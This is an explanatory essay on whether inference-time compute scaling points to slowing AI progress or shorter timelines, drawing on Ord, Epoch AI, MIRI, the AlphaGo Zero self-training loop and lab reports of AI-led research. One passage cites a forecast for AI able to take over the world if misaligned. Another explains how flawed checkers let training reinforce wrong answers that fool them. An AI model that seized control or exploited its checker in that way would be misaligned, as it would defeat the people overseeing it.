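# Does inference-time compute scaling signal a plateau in AI capability or a shorter timeline?

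## What inference-time compute is and why forecasters argue about it

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses each time someone runs it on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. For years, AI developers improved models mainly by making training runs bigger. Since late 2024, they have also raised performance by letting a trained model use far more computation on each task, which researchers call inference scaling. Few people dispute that this works on many hard problems, but forecasters disagree about what it implies for future progress. The turn to inference could mean that bigger training runs no longer yield worthwhile gains and progress will slow, or it could be a new source of gains that brings very capable AI sooner.

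### Three places to spend compute

A large language model goes through two stages of training before the public uses it. In the first, pre-training, the model takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a unit of text, about three-quarters of an English word). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to make the correct token slightly more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model has broad knowledge and can give quick, unreflective answers.

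Post-training comes next, and some of it teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The part that matters for this debate is reinforcement learning (RL) training, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the model is adjusted to make whatever led to the right answers more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method best because a computer can mark the answers.

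During inference, which happens after training, the model's weights don't change, and it produces its answer one token at a time. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so generating ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as much computation.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared a model to an employee. Pre-training is like the employee's schooling, and inference is like the time they get to do a job, such as a thousand minutes to write a client's report instead of ten. Both improve the report, and up to a point one can substitute for the other. Drawing on earlier estimates, Ord wrote in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that using ten times more inference on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times more pre-training.

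### Ways to spend more at inference

The most direct way to use more inference-time compute is a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Writing more lets the model break a problem into steps, catch a mistake and start again with a different approach. Models with only ordinary training make poor use of the extra length. A reasoning model is a model trained with RL to use a long chain of thought productively.

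A developer can also run the same question many times and pick an answer, either by taking the most common one or by having a separate program score them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports results for both methods on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school math students. With the same weights throughout, o1 got 74% of questions right with one attempt each, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts.

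Extra attempts help more when good answers can be reliably told from bad ones. OpenAI also entered a version of o1, trained further on programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where each contestant may submit 50 programs per problem. The model wrote many more candidates than that. When OpenAI used tests and a scoring program to choose the 50, the model earned 213 points; 50 chosen at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. OpenAI didn't need to select programs in that case because the contest's marking identified the best ones, but there is no equivalent marking for work such as a client's report.

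Inference-time compute can also run agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Several agents can run at once, working on different parts of a task or making separate attempts at it. Ord noted in 2026 that OpenAI's recent swarms of agents had become very large, including one with 1,200 agents.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguish "serial" scaling, where one attempt runs longer, from "parallel" scaling, where the same budget is split among several shorter attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works inside a persistent environment, such as a codebase, and each step builds on the last.

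### From game-playing programs to o1 and o3

The use of extra inference-time compute to improve performance predates language models. Chess programs have long played better by examining more positions before each move. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, ran its neural network thousands of times while searching through possible moves and replies.

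OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The model scored 74% on AIME questions, while the company's previous model, GPT-4o, averaged 12% on the same questions. OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with more RL training and, separately, with more computation while answering. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whose posts from that month appear in *Beware of the new scaling paradigm*, wrote that the company was no longer "bottlenecked by pretraining". He hoped later versions would work on a problem for days or weeks.

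The timing strongly influenced how people read the result. Within weeks, press reports quoted unnamed employees of leading AI companies saying that much larger pre-training runs had brought only modest gains. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5 had used about ten times the compute of GPT-4 and had disappointed the company, though he said not everyone agrees.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI showed a successor, o3, whose test results revealed how expensive inference scaling could be. The test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy and earlier language models had mostly failed; GPT-4o scored 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts it solved 87.5%, a gain of 12 points for about 172 times the compute.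 The larger run used 57 million tokens per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later put the cost per puzzle at $26 for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one, compared with the $5 or so it had paid people.

Accounts of that test often leave out that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. ARC Prize also said that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores, so the benefit of inference compute depends on training a model that can use it.

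Reasoning models have since become standard. The main experiment of McFadyen and colleagues used six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all of which have a setting that controls how much they reason.

### A bill paid once and a bill paid at every use

Economists of AI care where the compute goes because additional queries lower the training cost per query but not the inference cost. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model, and customers send it 10 billion queries before a successor replaces it. Training then costs one cent per query. Suppose also that generating a 1,000-token answer costs another cent. If customers send 100 billion queries instead, the training cost falls to a tenth of a cent per query, but the inference cost remains one cent because each query still needs its own 1,000 tokens.

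Suppose the developer now raises the tokens per query thirtyfold. Teaching the model to use the longer chain of thought might add 1% to the training cost. Inference rises to 30 cents a query, and that figure doesn't fall as the number of queries grows. If the developer had increased training spending thirtyfold instead, training would have cost $3 billion, which is 30 cents a query over 10 billion queries but only 3 cents over 100 billion.

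| Invented case | Training bill | Inference cost per query | Total per query, 10 billion queries | Total per query, 100 billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | 1 cent | 2 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 30 times the tokens per query | $101 million | 30 cents | 31 cents | 30.1 cents |
| 30 times the training | $3 billion | 1 cent | 31 cents | 4 cents |

The bottom row makes training look slightly better than it is, because a model with a bigger pre-training run usually has more weights and so needs more compute to generate each token.

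In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimated that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than the models they were built on, but that most of their headline results needed about 30 times as much inference. He wrote that such inference costs "can't be made up in volume".

One advantage of inference over training is that the user can choose how much compute each task gets. A hard proof can get a thousand times the usual budget and a recipe request the minimum, whereas a bigger pre-training run raises the cost of every request. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from a research group that tracks AI trends, accepts that adding users does not spread out the cost of inference, but points out that reaching any given level of capability gets much cheaper each year.

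### What people mean by a plateau

The word "plateau" turns up on every side of this argument, and it covers three separate claims.

"Plateau" can mean that a single model's score rises and then levels off as it uses more tokens with its weights fixed. It can also mean that one kind of compute scaling has stopped producing gains, as many people believe happened to pre-training after GPT-4. Or it can mean that progress at the frontier is slowing, so the best available model improves less each year than it used to. Only the last meaning is directly about timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level.

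A model's performance can level off as inference spending rises even while newer models keep improving, so a flat curve for this year's model is poor evidence about next year's. METR, a research organisation, tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In December 2025 Ord examined METR's curves of time horizon against money spent and found that every AI agent on the chart eventually stalled as its budget grew. Yet the record time horizon had been growing exponentially for seven years, because each new generation of models stalled at a higher point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports the same pattern. In every release period, performance flattens past some number of tokens, and models with more training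 compute score higher at any inference budget.

One kind of scaling can also stop producing gains without a general slowdown, provided that another takes over. If pre-training did stall after GPT-4, the jump from 12% to 74% on the AIME came afterwards and by a different route. One exam is weak evidence about AI as a whole, but it does show that a stall in pre-training doesn't imply a stall in progress. Ord accepts this, and in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) he compares the possibility to Moore's law, the long doubling trend in computer chips, where a steady rise may consist of many S-shaped curves stacked end to end. He worries that nobody can count on the next curve arriving in time.

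Whether scaling has "stopped paying" also depends on money, which a performance chart may not show. OpenAI's charts for o1 put compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. The line can stay straight while each further gain costs ten times as much as the one before, and a developer may decide the next gain is too expensive long before the line bends.

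### Three readings of the same bills

Forecasts hardly moved when o3 appeared. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong shortly afterwards, noted that the forecasting site Metaculus had brought its date for "Strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence on a demanding definition) forward by about a year, to mid-2031. That was still within the range of its forecasts since 2023. People who have argued the question in detail hold more definite views.

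Ord argues that because pre-training has stalled and RL training scales poorly, more of the remaining gains must come from costly inference, which "lengthens timelines". The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment under *Scaling inference*, argues that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor, which can then solve the same problems with less computation, so capability climbs faster. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, suspects that most of the recent rise in spending reflects longer tasks, which would also cost more if humans did them.

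The camps overlap. Ord took the feedback route seriously in his February 2025 paper for Forethought, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a version of the same paper, lists shorter timelines as a possible result. Gwern thinks the gains from extra search on a fixed model run out quickly. He and Ord disagree about whether companies can turn what the search finds into a better model.

Much policy depends on who is right. Ord gave 80,000 Hours the example of a system that does human-level work. If it cost 10 cents an hour to run, companies would try to move all kinds of jobs onto it at once. At $10,000 an hour, it might change very little at first, and governments would have time to study it. High running costs would also make stolen weights less useful to a thief without many chips, but they would create problems for existing rules. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models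 trained with more than 10^25 operations, on the assumption that training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that a developer could keep a training run under such a threshold and still reach frontier-level performance by using more compute when the model runs.

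## The case that reliance on inference means slower progress ahead

Ord built his case for slower progress over a series of essays that began in January 2025. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. AI improved quickly for several years largely because developers kept multiplying the compute they spent on pre-training. Doing so no longer brings practical gains large enough to justify the expense.
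2. RL training then brought cheap gains, but only because developers had been spending almost nothing on it. Once it costs as much as pre-training, multiplying it again multiplies the whole training bill.
3. That leaves inference as the main kind of compute developers can still scale up, and somebody has to pay for it again with every user and every query.
4. A recurring cost is much harder to keep multiplying than a one-off cost, because a larger number of customers doesn't spread it out.
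5. So adding compute will push AI forward less than it has since 2020, unless someone finds a new way to use it.

The claim about RL rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose a pre-training run uses 100 units of compute, and the developer increases RL compute tenfold at each step.

| RL training | Pre-training plus RL | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 101 units | |
| 10 units | 110 units | 1.1 times |
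| 100 units | 200 units | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 units | 1,100 units | 5.5 times |

Ord guesses that o1 and o3 sat roughly in the first two rows, so the step between them took little extra compute. A chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row, and by October Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He also estimates that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute, which makes the fourth row look like a poor use of compute.

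Inference costs recur with every question. Suppose a subscriber's $20 a month just covers the compute used to answer their questions. If the next big improvement takes 100 times as much inference per question, answering the same questions would cost $2,000 a month. Either the subscriber would have to pay that, or the price of compute would have to fall a long way first.

### The scaling paradox

Ord's doubts about compute go back further than reasoning models. In 2020 OpenAI researchers measured how a language model's loss changes as its training compute grows. Loss is a score for how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. They found that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05:

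L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, because the multiplier F must satisfy F^0.05 = 2, which gives F = 2^20 = 1,048,576. Doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%.

OpenAI's graph covers almost exactly this range, with the loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), which set out the calculation, gives similar exponents for training data and the number of weights. They imply that halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much data or 8,000 times as many weights, if the other inputs to training aren't limiting the model.

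AI nevertheless improved very quickly. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times that of GPT-3. By the formula, loss fell by about 19% at each step, yet users noticed a large change. Ord explains this by saying that AI progress has been impressive per year but poor per unit of compute. The companies could accept the poor returns because their initial spending was small enough to increase thousands of times over before they ran out of money, and because they thought the eventual rewards might be enormous.

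The exponent alone can't predict a slowdown, because it was just as bad in 2020, before several years of rapid progress. A slowdown depends on how much room is left to raise spending. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the next halving of the error would take another millionfold increase, and that after that it is "probably" game over. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given result, but he thinks they don't change the exponent.

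Loss is also a poor measure of a model's value to its users, and a small improvement in prediction might be worth a lot of money. A commenter in Tremlett and Ord's discussion thread raised this objection, citing OpenAI charts that show the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord believes the figures but doubts that the compute caused the revenue. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. The direction of causation may not matter much for how long spending can keep growing, though, because a company whose revenue triples can triple its compute either way. The argument for a slowdown holds only if revenue grows more slowly than the cost of the next improvement.

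### How a logarithmic axis makes rising costs look like steady progress

Companies' charts of inference scaling make the costs easy to miss. Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in inference often takes a model from about 20% to about 80% on a test of reasoning. Suppose the model scores 20% when inference costs $1 per question, 50% at $10 and 80% at $100. A logarithmic axis spaces those amounts evenly, so the scores form a straight line and the model seems to improve at a constant rate.

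If the same results are plotted on an ordinary axis ten centimetres wide, the $1 result sits one millimetre from the left edge, the $10 result one centimetre from it, and the $100 result at the far right. The line rises steeply, then flattens into a long, shallow slope. The first 30-point gain cost an extra $9, and the next cost an extra $90.

OpenAI's charts for o1 also left the numbers off the compute axis, although Ord could tell from the spacing that each chart covered about a hundredfold increase. The 2020 graphs are even harder to read by eye. Both axes are logarithmic, and the researchers cropped each graph so that its line runs from corner to corner, which makes the line look equally steep whatever the exponent.

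There is a fair case for drawing the charts with a logarithmic axis. If the price of compute falls by a steady percentage each year, each equal step along that axis takes about the same time to become affordable.

It is more useful to compare two models at the same level of spending. On a chart of score against spending, the newer model's line sits above the older one's if the model itself has improved, but only extends it to the right if the higher score came from a bigger budget. Early in 2025, Ord saw little evidence of improvement between o1 and o3 on such a chart. By October, he read OpenAI's results as showing that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which is a real gain but a modest one compared with the headline scores.

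### What Ord forecast, and when

In the discussion with Tremlett, Ord wrote on 3 February 2026 that his view was "something like" the claim that the strength of the "tail-wind that has driven much of AI progress since 2020 will halve". In this view, compute would still be important, but it would no longer be the main factor in who is ahead or how fast the field moves. When a commenter asked whether he meant a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, he replied that no constant factor described the slowdown well. He was not predicting that progress at any given moment would run at half speed.

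Even if the contribution from compute literally halved, overall progress would slow by less than half. *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates that training compute grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these are equivalent to a twelvefold yearly increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, halving the contribution from compute turns its fourfold growth into twofold, so the combined increase becomes sixfold, which on that scale is about 72% of the old pace. Ord didn't derive his forecast this way, and the slowdown could be larger, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

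On 16 February he said he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and that his predictions were "more about appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought RL training could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. A lot of new computing capacity was also about to arrive. METR's time horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference, a cost the headline figures exclude. Strong results in 2026 are therefore only weak evidence against his forecast, which can't be seriously tested until 2027.

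He acknowledges that a new kind of scaling might arrive in time, as the next in a series of S-shaped curves. He doesn't expect companies to abandon any of the existing kinds, and suggests that a sensible split between pre-training, RL and inference might be 3:1:2, with the pre-training share shrinking as good text runs out. He takes no position on whether the official scaling laws will continue to hold, because his claim is about practical usefulness.

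He also thinks the gains from RL, and to a lesser extent from inference, are concentrated in work where a computer can check the answer and where AI companies have chosen to do a lot of training. Benchmarks tend to cover the same kind of work. If he is right, scores in mathematics and programming could keep rising while progress slows in work that a computer can't check.

Ord is still not confident that powerful AI is far away. In March 2026 he published a forecast for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median year was 2038, his 80% range was three to a hundred years away, and he gave about a one in five chance of it arriving within five years.

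### Did pre-training stop working, or did something cheaper come along?

The weakest step in the argument is inferring what companies found from what they did. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first new GPT model to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI may have been giving up on bigger training runs, but it would have done the same if pre-training still worked as well as ever and it had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

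Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues for the second explanation. It assumes, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, so tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million and tripling post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI judges that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training. A company would choose the same improvement at a hundredth of the price whether or not pre-training still produced the gains it used to.

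Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance, though it warns that this figure is rough, rests on limited data, and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new training to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute for the necessary experiments, all of which are harder to supply for a larger model. OpenAI also faced pressure from Anthropic, whose models had been beating its own at programming. OpenAI hadn't cut back on compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

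Chips were also scarce. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which draws heavily on Epoch AI's work, a training run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have taken about 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

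A shortage of chips slows the scaling of pre-training even if pre-training still works. Making models 100 times larger every two years would require a company's computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years might be feasible, but would still require nearly fivefold growth a year. So even if pre-training recovers completely, progress may not return to its old pace. Ord's conclusion would then be partly right, but for a reason that has little to do with inference.

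GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a direct test of whether more pre-training still improves models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow worked out how benchmark scores rose with pre-training compute across eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, then used the result to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 met or slightly beat the prediction. The comparison is somewhat generous to GPT-4.5, because OpenAI also had two years of better methods to use. Still, a tenfold increase in compute is much smaller than the 70-fold steps between earlier generations. By the 2020 formula, it should lower the loss by 11%, compared with 19% for the earlier steps, so people who expected a jump as large as GPT-4's were bound to be disappointed.

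The model was also expensive to run. Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, list OpenAI's prices as $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. This makes Ord's distinction between one-off and recurring costs less clear. By his own arithmetic, the standard way of using ten times more training compute makes a model about three times larger, and so about three times as expensive per token. The move away from giant models may have been partly an attempt to save on inference, although Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could instead have trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

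Grok 4's performance is harder to explain by price alone. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One explanation is that xAI's methods lagged behind its spending.

The shortage of good text is a harder problem because more chips won't fix it. Ord cites court documents in which Meta's Llama 3 team called LibGen, a pirate library of books, "essential" to matching the best models. The web holds about 30 times as much text as a GPT-4-level training run uses, but most of it is of lower quality. Models may, however, be able to write some of the missing data themselves.

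The two explanations imply different futures once RL training is no longer cheap. Epoch AI said in September 2025 that post-training couldn't keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. It expected companies to return to larger training runs after that, and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. But it added that the old trend might not last long. Ord also expects some return to pre-training, to "eke" out what is left. They disagree mainly about how much is left to gain.

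OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so the release alone doesn't settle the matter. Josh You didn't expect a new run of 10^27 operations before 2027. For now, the evidence supports a weaker first premise than Ord's: pre-training became a worse investment than the alternatives, and chips and data limit how fast it can grow.

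### Sceptics who don't rely on the cost of inference

Some well-known critics of language models expect them to hit a ceiling for reasons unrelated to the cost of inference. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that learning to predict text doesn't give a system a working understanding of the physical world, so it can't lead to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those they trained on, and that developers need to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. Both made these arguments before o1 existed.

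Ord suggests that exponential growth in compute "may also be masking fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms". But he thinks that fixing them could speed up progress. People become generally intelligent without reading an entire internet's worth of text, so a far more efficient way of learning must be possible. If someone finds it, the data centres that companies built for the inefficient methods will be ready to run it.

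## The case that inference scaling brings powerful AI sooner

Ord's argument about recurring costs concerns inference that customers pay for, but AI companies also run models for their own purposes. If a company uses an expensive run to find a better training method or to generate text that improves the next model, it pays for that run once and every later user benefits. Having more customers spreads out this cost, as it does with training.

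There are two arguments for shorter timelines, and either could be right without the other. The early-access argument is that heavy inference produces results now that would otherwise require a later model, and that developers can use those results to speed up AI research. Gwern makes the training-loop argument, which is that developers can train the next model on what heavy inference finds, so that it gets the same results with less compute and can go on to harder problems.

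### Reaching a later model's abilities early

If Ord's exchange rate between inference and pre-training also held for a second tenfold increase, a hundredfold increase in inference would improve performance as much as roughly 10 to 100 times the pre-training compute. Ord's paper for GovAI cites an Epoch AI finding that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, a tenfold increase took about 17 months and a hundredfold increase almost three years. Someone willing to pay a hundred times as much per task could therefore have had the later model's performance between 17 months and almost three years sooner.

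MIRI's analysis includes measurements on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with about 111,000. A user of the weaker models could match that score by using 14 times as many tokens.

The head start from inference scaling gets longer if training compute grows more slowly, as Ord expects. If training compute only doubles each year, a tenfold increase takes more than three years, and anyone who can get the same result from inference skips that wait. The head start is limited, because every model tested so far levels off at some inference budget. Getting a later model's performance early also moves only some dates forward, and doesn't speed up progress afterwards unless people use the early system to do AI research.

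Ord thinks the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace, so most customers would have little reason to pay for them at first, though safety researchers could already be studying them.

An AI company is in a different position. If OpenAI's research compute cost the projected $9 billion in 2025, a discovery that made that compute 1% more productive would be worth $90 million a year. That would pay to run one copy of Ord's hypothetical $10,000-an-hour worker continuously for a year, and the company would keep the discovery afterwards.

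AI companies seem to be using a lot of inference internally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself. A share that grew a hundredfold must have started at 1% or less, so it could still be small.

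The supply of chips limits this use of inference because it determines how many copies of a compute-heavy system can work at once, and those copies compete with experiments for the same hardware. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training runs. A system that suggests ten times as many ideas won't make research ten times faster if the company only has enough compute to test the same number as before.

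### How a company could train the gains back in

In outline, each round of the training loop has four steps:

1. Run the current model on a large set of problems, with far more inference than a customer would pay for.
2. Check the answers and throw away the ones that fail.
3. Train the model on the rest until it can produce answers of the same quality with much less inference.
4. Start again with the new model and harder problems.

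Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of short attempts. If it makes 64 attempts at each problem, it has a 96% chance of getting at least one right, and a reliable checker will find it. The company trains the model on the correct solutions, and it now succeeds in, say, half its attempts. Customers then get most of the benefit of 64 attempts while paying for only one or two.

The next round of training can use problems that were previously too hard. Suppose the old model solved a harder kind of problem only once in 10,000 attempts, so 64 attempts would almost always have failed. If training has raised the new model's success rate to one in 50, 64 attempts at each problem will solve nearly three-quarters of them, and the company can train on those solutions.

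Ord calls the process iterated distillation and amplification. In the first step, amplification, extra inference makes the model perform better than it normally would. In the third step, distillation, training moves that performance into the weights. He credits several independent inventors. Thomas Anthony and colleagues published a version called expert iteration in 2017, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed another as a way to train AI safely.

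*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge, by building a training signal for hard problems from the solutions to easier ones. A person splits a task into pieces that the current AI can handle, and the AI then learns from the combined answer to do the whole task in one go. OpenAI's summary contrasts this method, which starts without a training signal, with expert iteration, which strengthens an existing one, such as the result of a game.

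### How the loop worked in Go

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example of the loop working. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network can play on its own by choosing the move with the highest probability.

Before each move, DeepMind's program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to pick promising moves and judge the resulting positions. This search took about 0.4 seconds and usually produced a better move than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network guided the next round of searches.

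In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network starting from random play, without any human games. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. They then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared it with earlier programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

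| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, with no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with five seconds of search per move | 5,185 |

Without search, the network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. After training, the network's weights alone could produce a level of play that had recently required a great deal of computation at every move.

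But the network alone was 2,130 Elo points weaker than the network with search, which implies odds of more than 100,000 to one in a game between them. Many rounds of distillation had made the network far stronger but had not made search unnecessary. If language models behave the same way, people who want the best available performance will keep paying a lot for inference, even as the performance of a few rounds earlier becomes cheap.

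Ord calculates that the 40-day run went through about 1,160 rounds, or roughly one every 50 minutes. Its performance eventually plateaued far above that of any human player. Part of the improvement came from the network's design rather than the loop. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, two changes to the older design added about 600 Elo points each.

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules determine who has won, the program can play as many games as its computing power allows, and it always has an equally strong opponent. Work such as writing a client's report has none of these advantages.

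### What language-model developers have shown

Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, which would be one iteration of the loop. He treats the reports as unconfirmed.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described something close to a single round in its paper on the reasoning model R1. It ran a partly trained version of R1 on a large set of problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, retrained its base model on them and some other material, and then did more RL training. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on the solutions. One with 32 billion weights scored 73% on the AIME, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same small model directly with RL instead.

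Distillation clearly transferred some ability in that case, and the smaller models cost less per token. But they had learned to write long chains of thought like the ones they trained on. The cost argument depends on the further step of getting the same answers from a short chain of thought.

A more modest use of inference during training is to produce better text for pre-training. Ord describes a company that generates many proofs and programs, tests them, and adds the best to the training data for its next base model. It could also edit generated essays heavily and keep the most original and accurate, or use a strong model to remove poor human writing. This could ease the shortage of good text and restart the scaling of pre-training, even if the full loop never succeeds.

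In October 2025, Ord wrote that AI companies had not visibly succeeded with the full loop in language models, and that this "should give pause". In an August 2026 analysis for MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla found the situation much the same. Public data couldn't show whether companies were running the loop, though he thought the preconditions were "clearly in place".

Reasoning text to train on is becoming cheap to generate. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, or by a factor of 27 using a different average that excluded one extreme case. At those rates, solutions that cost $1 million to generate would cost between about $14,000 and $37,000 a year later. Companies have also been training smaller models on more text than would minimize training costs, which makes each token cheaper to generate.

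The falling price helps less at the frontier because it applies to solutions of a fixed quality. A company trying to improve its best model needs solutions that the model can't already produce cheaply, so each round of improvement starts with expensive solutions again. But falling prices let the company make far more attempts at each problem, and try a wider range of problems, for the same money.

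### Where the loop can fail

The checker has to become more accurate as the problems get harder. Suppose it passes every correct answer but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. The table shows how many of the answers it passes are right, and compares it with a checker that passes only 0.1% of wrong answers.

| Share of attempts that are right | Share of kept answers that are right, if 5% of wrong ones pass | The same, if 0.1% of wrong ones pass |
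|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 51% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 83% |

The first checker is good enough when the model is right half the time. But heavy inference is supposed to help with problems the model solves once in 200 attempts, and on those, more than nine in ten of the examples the model learns from would be wrong.

The mistakes are also systematic, because a wrong answer that gets past the checker has some feature that fools it, and training makes the model more likely to produce that feature again. Unless someone improves the checker, it will pass more of the same mistakes in the next round. This is a serious obstacle for work such as legal advice or business strategy, where the checker would have to be another model or a person with little time. Christiano's method of splitting up tasks was an attempt to deal with this problem, but it is still unclear whether it works on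 large, messy tasks.

The gains may also be limited to subjects where answers are easy to check. Ord raises the possibility that the loop works only for mathematics and programming, giving superhuman ability in a few areas. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even unlimited compute might not take current methods past a plateau in subjects where there is no clean way to rate an answer. But programming is a large part of AI research, so progress there could still shorten timelines by speeding up work on everything else.

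Even with a perfect checker, each round might add less than the one before. Ord lists several ways this could happen: distillation might need a larger model every time, each round might take too long, or the engineering problems might take years to solve. If the model has to keep growing, each token takes more compute, which offsets some of the saving from shorter answers. His broader doubts about RL training also apply, because training on checked answers has much in common with RL.

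### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic has published the most direct figures. In September 2026 it reported that Claude, its family of models, had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of it.

The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released the same month, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude had finished its part instantly, with the rest taking as long as before, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

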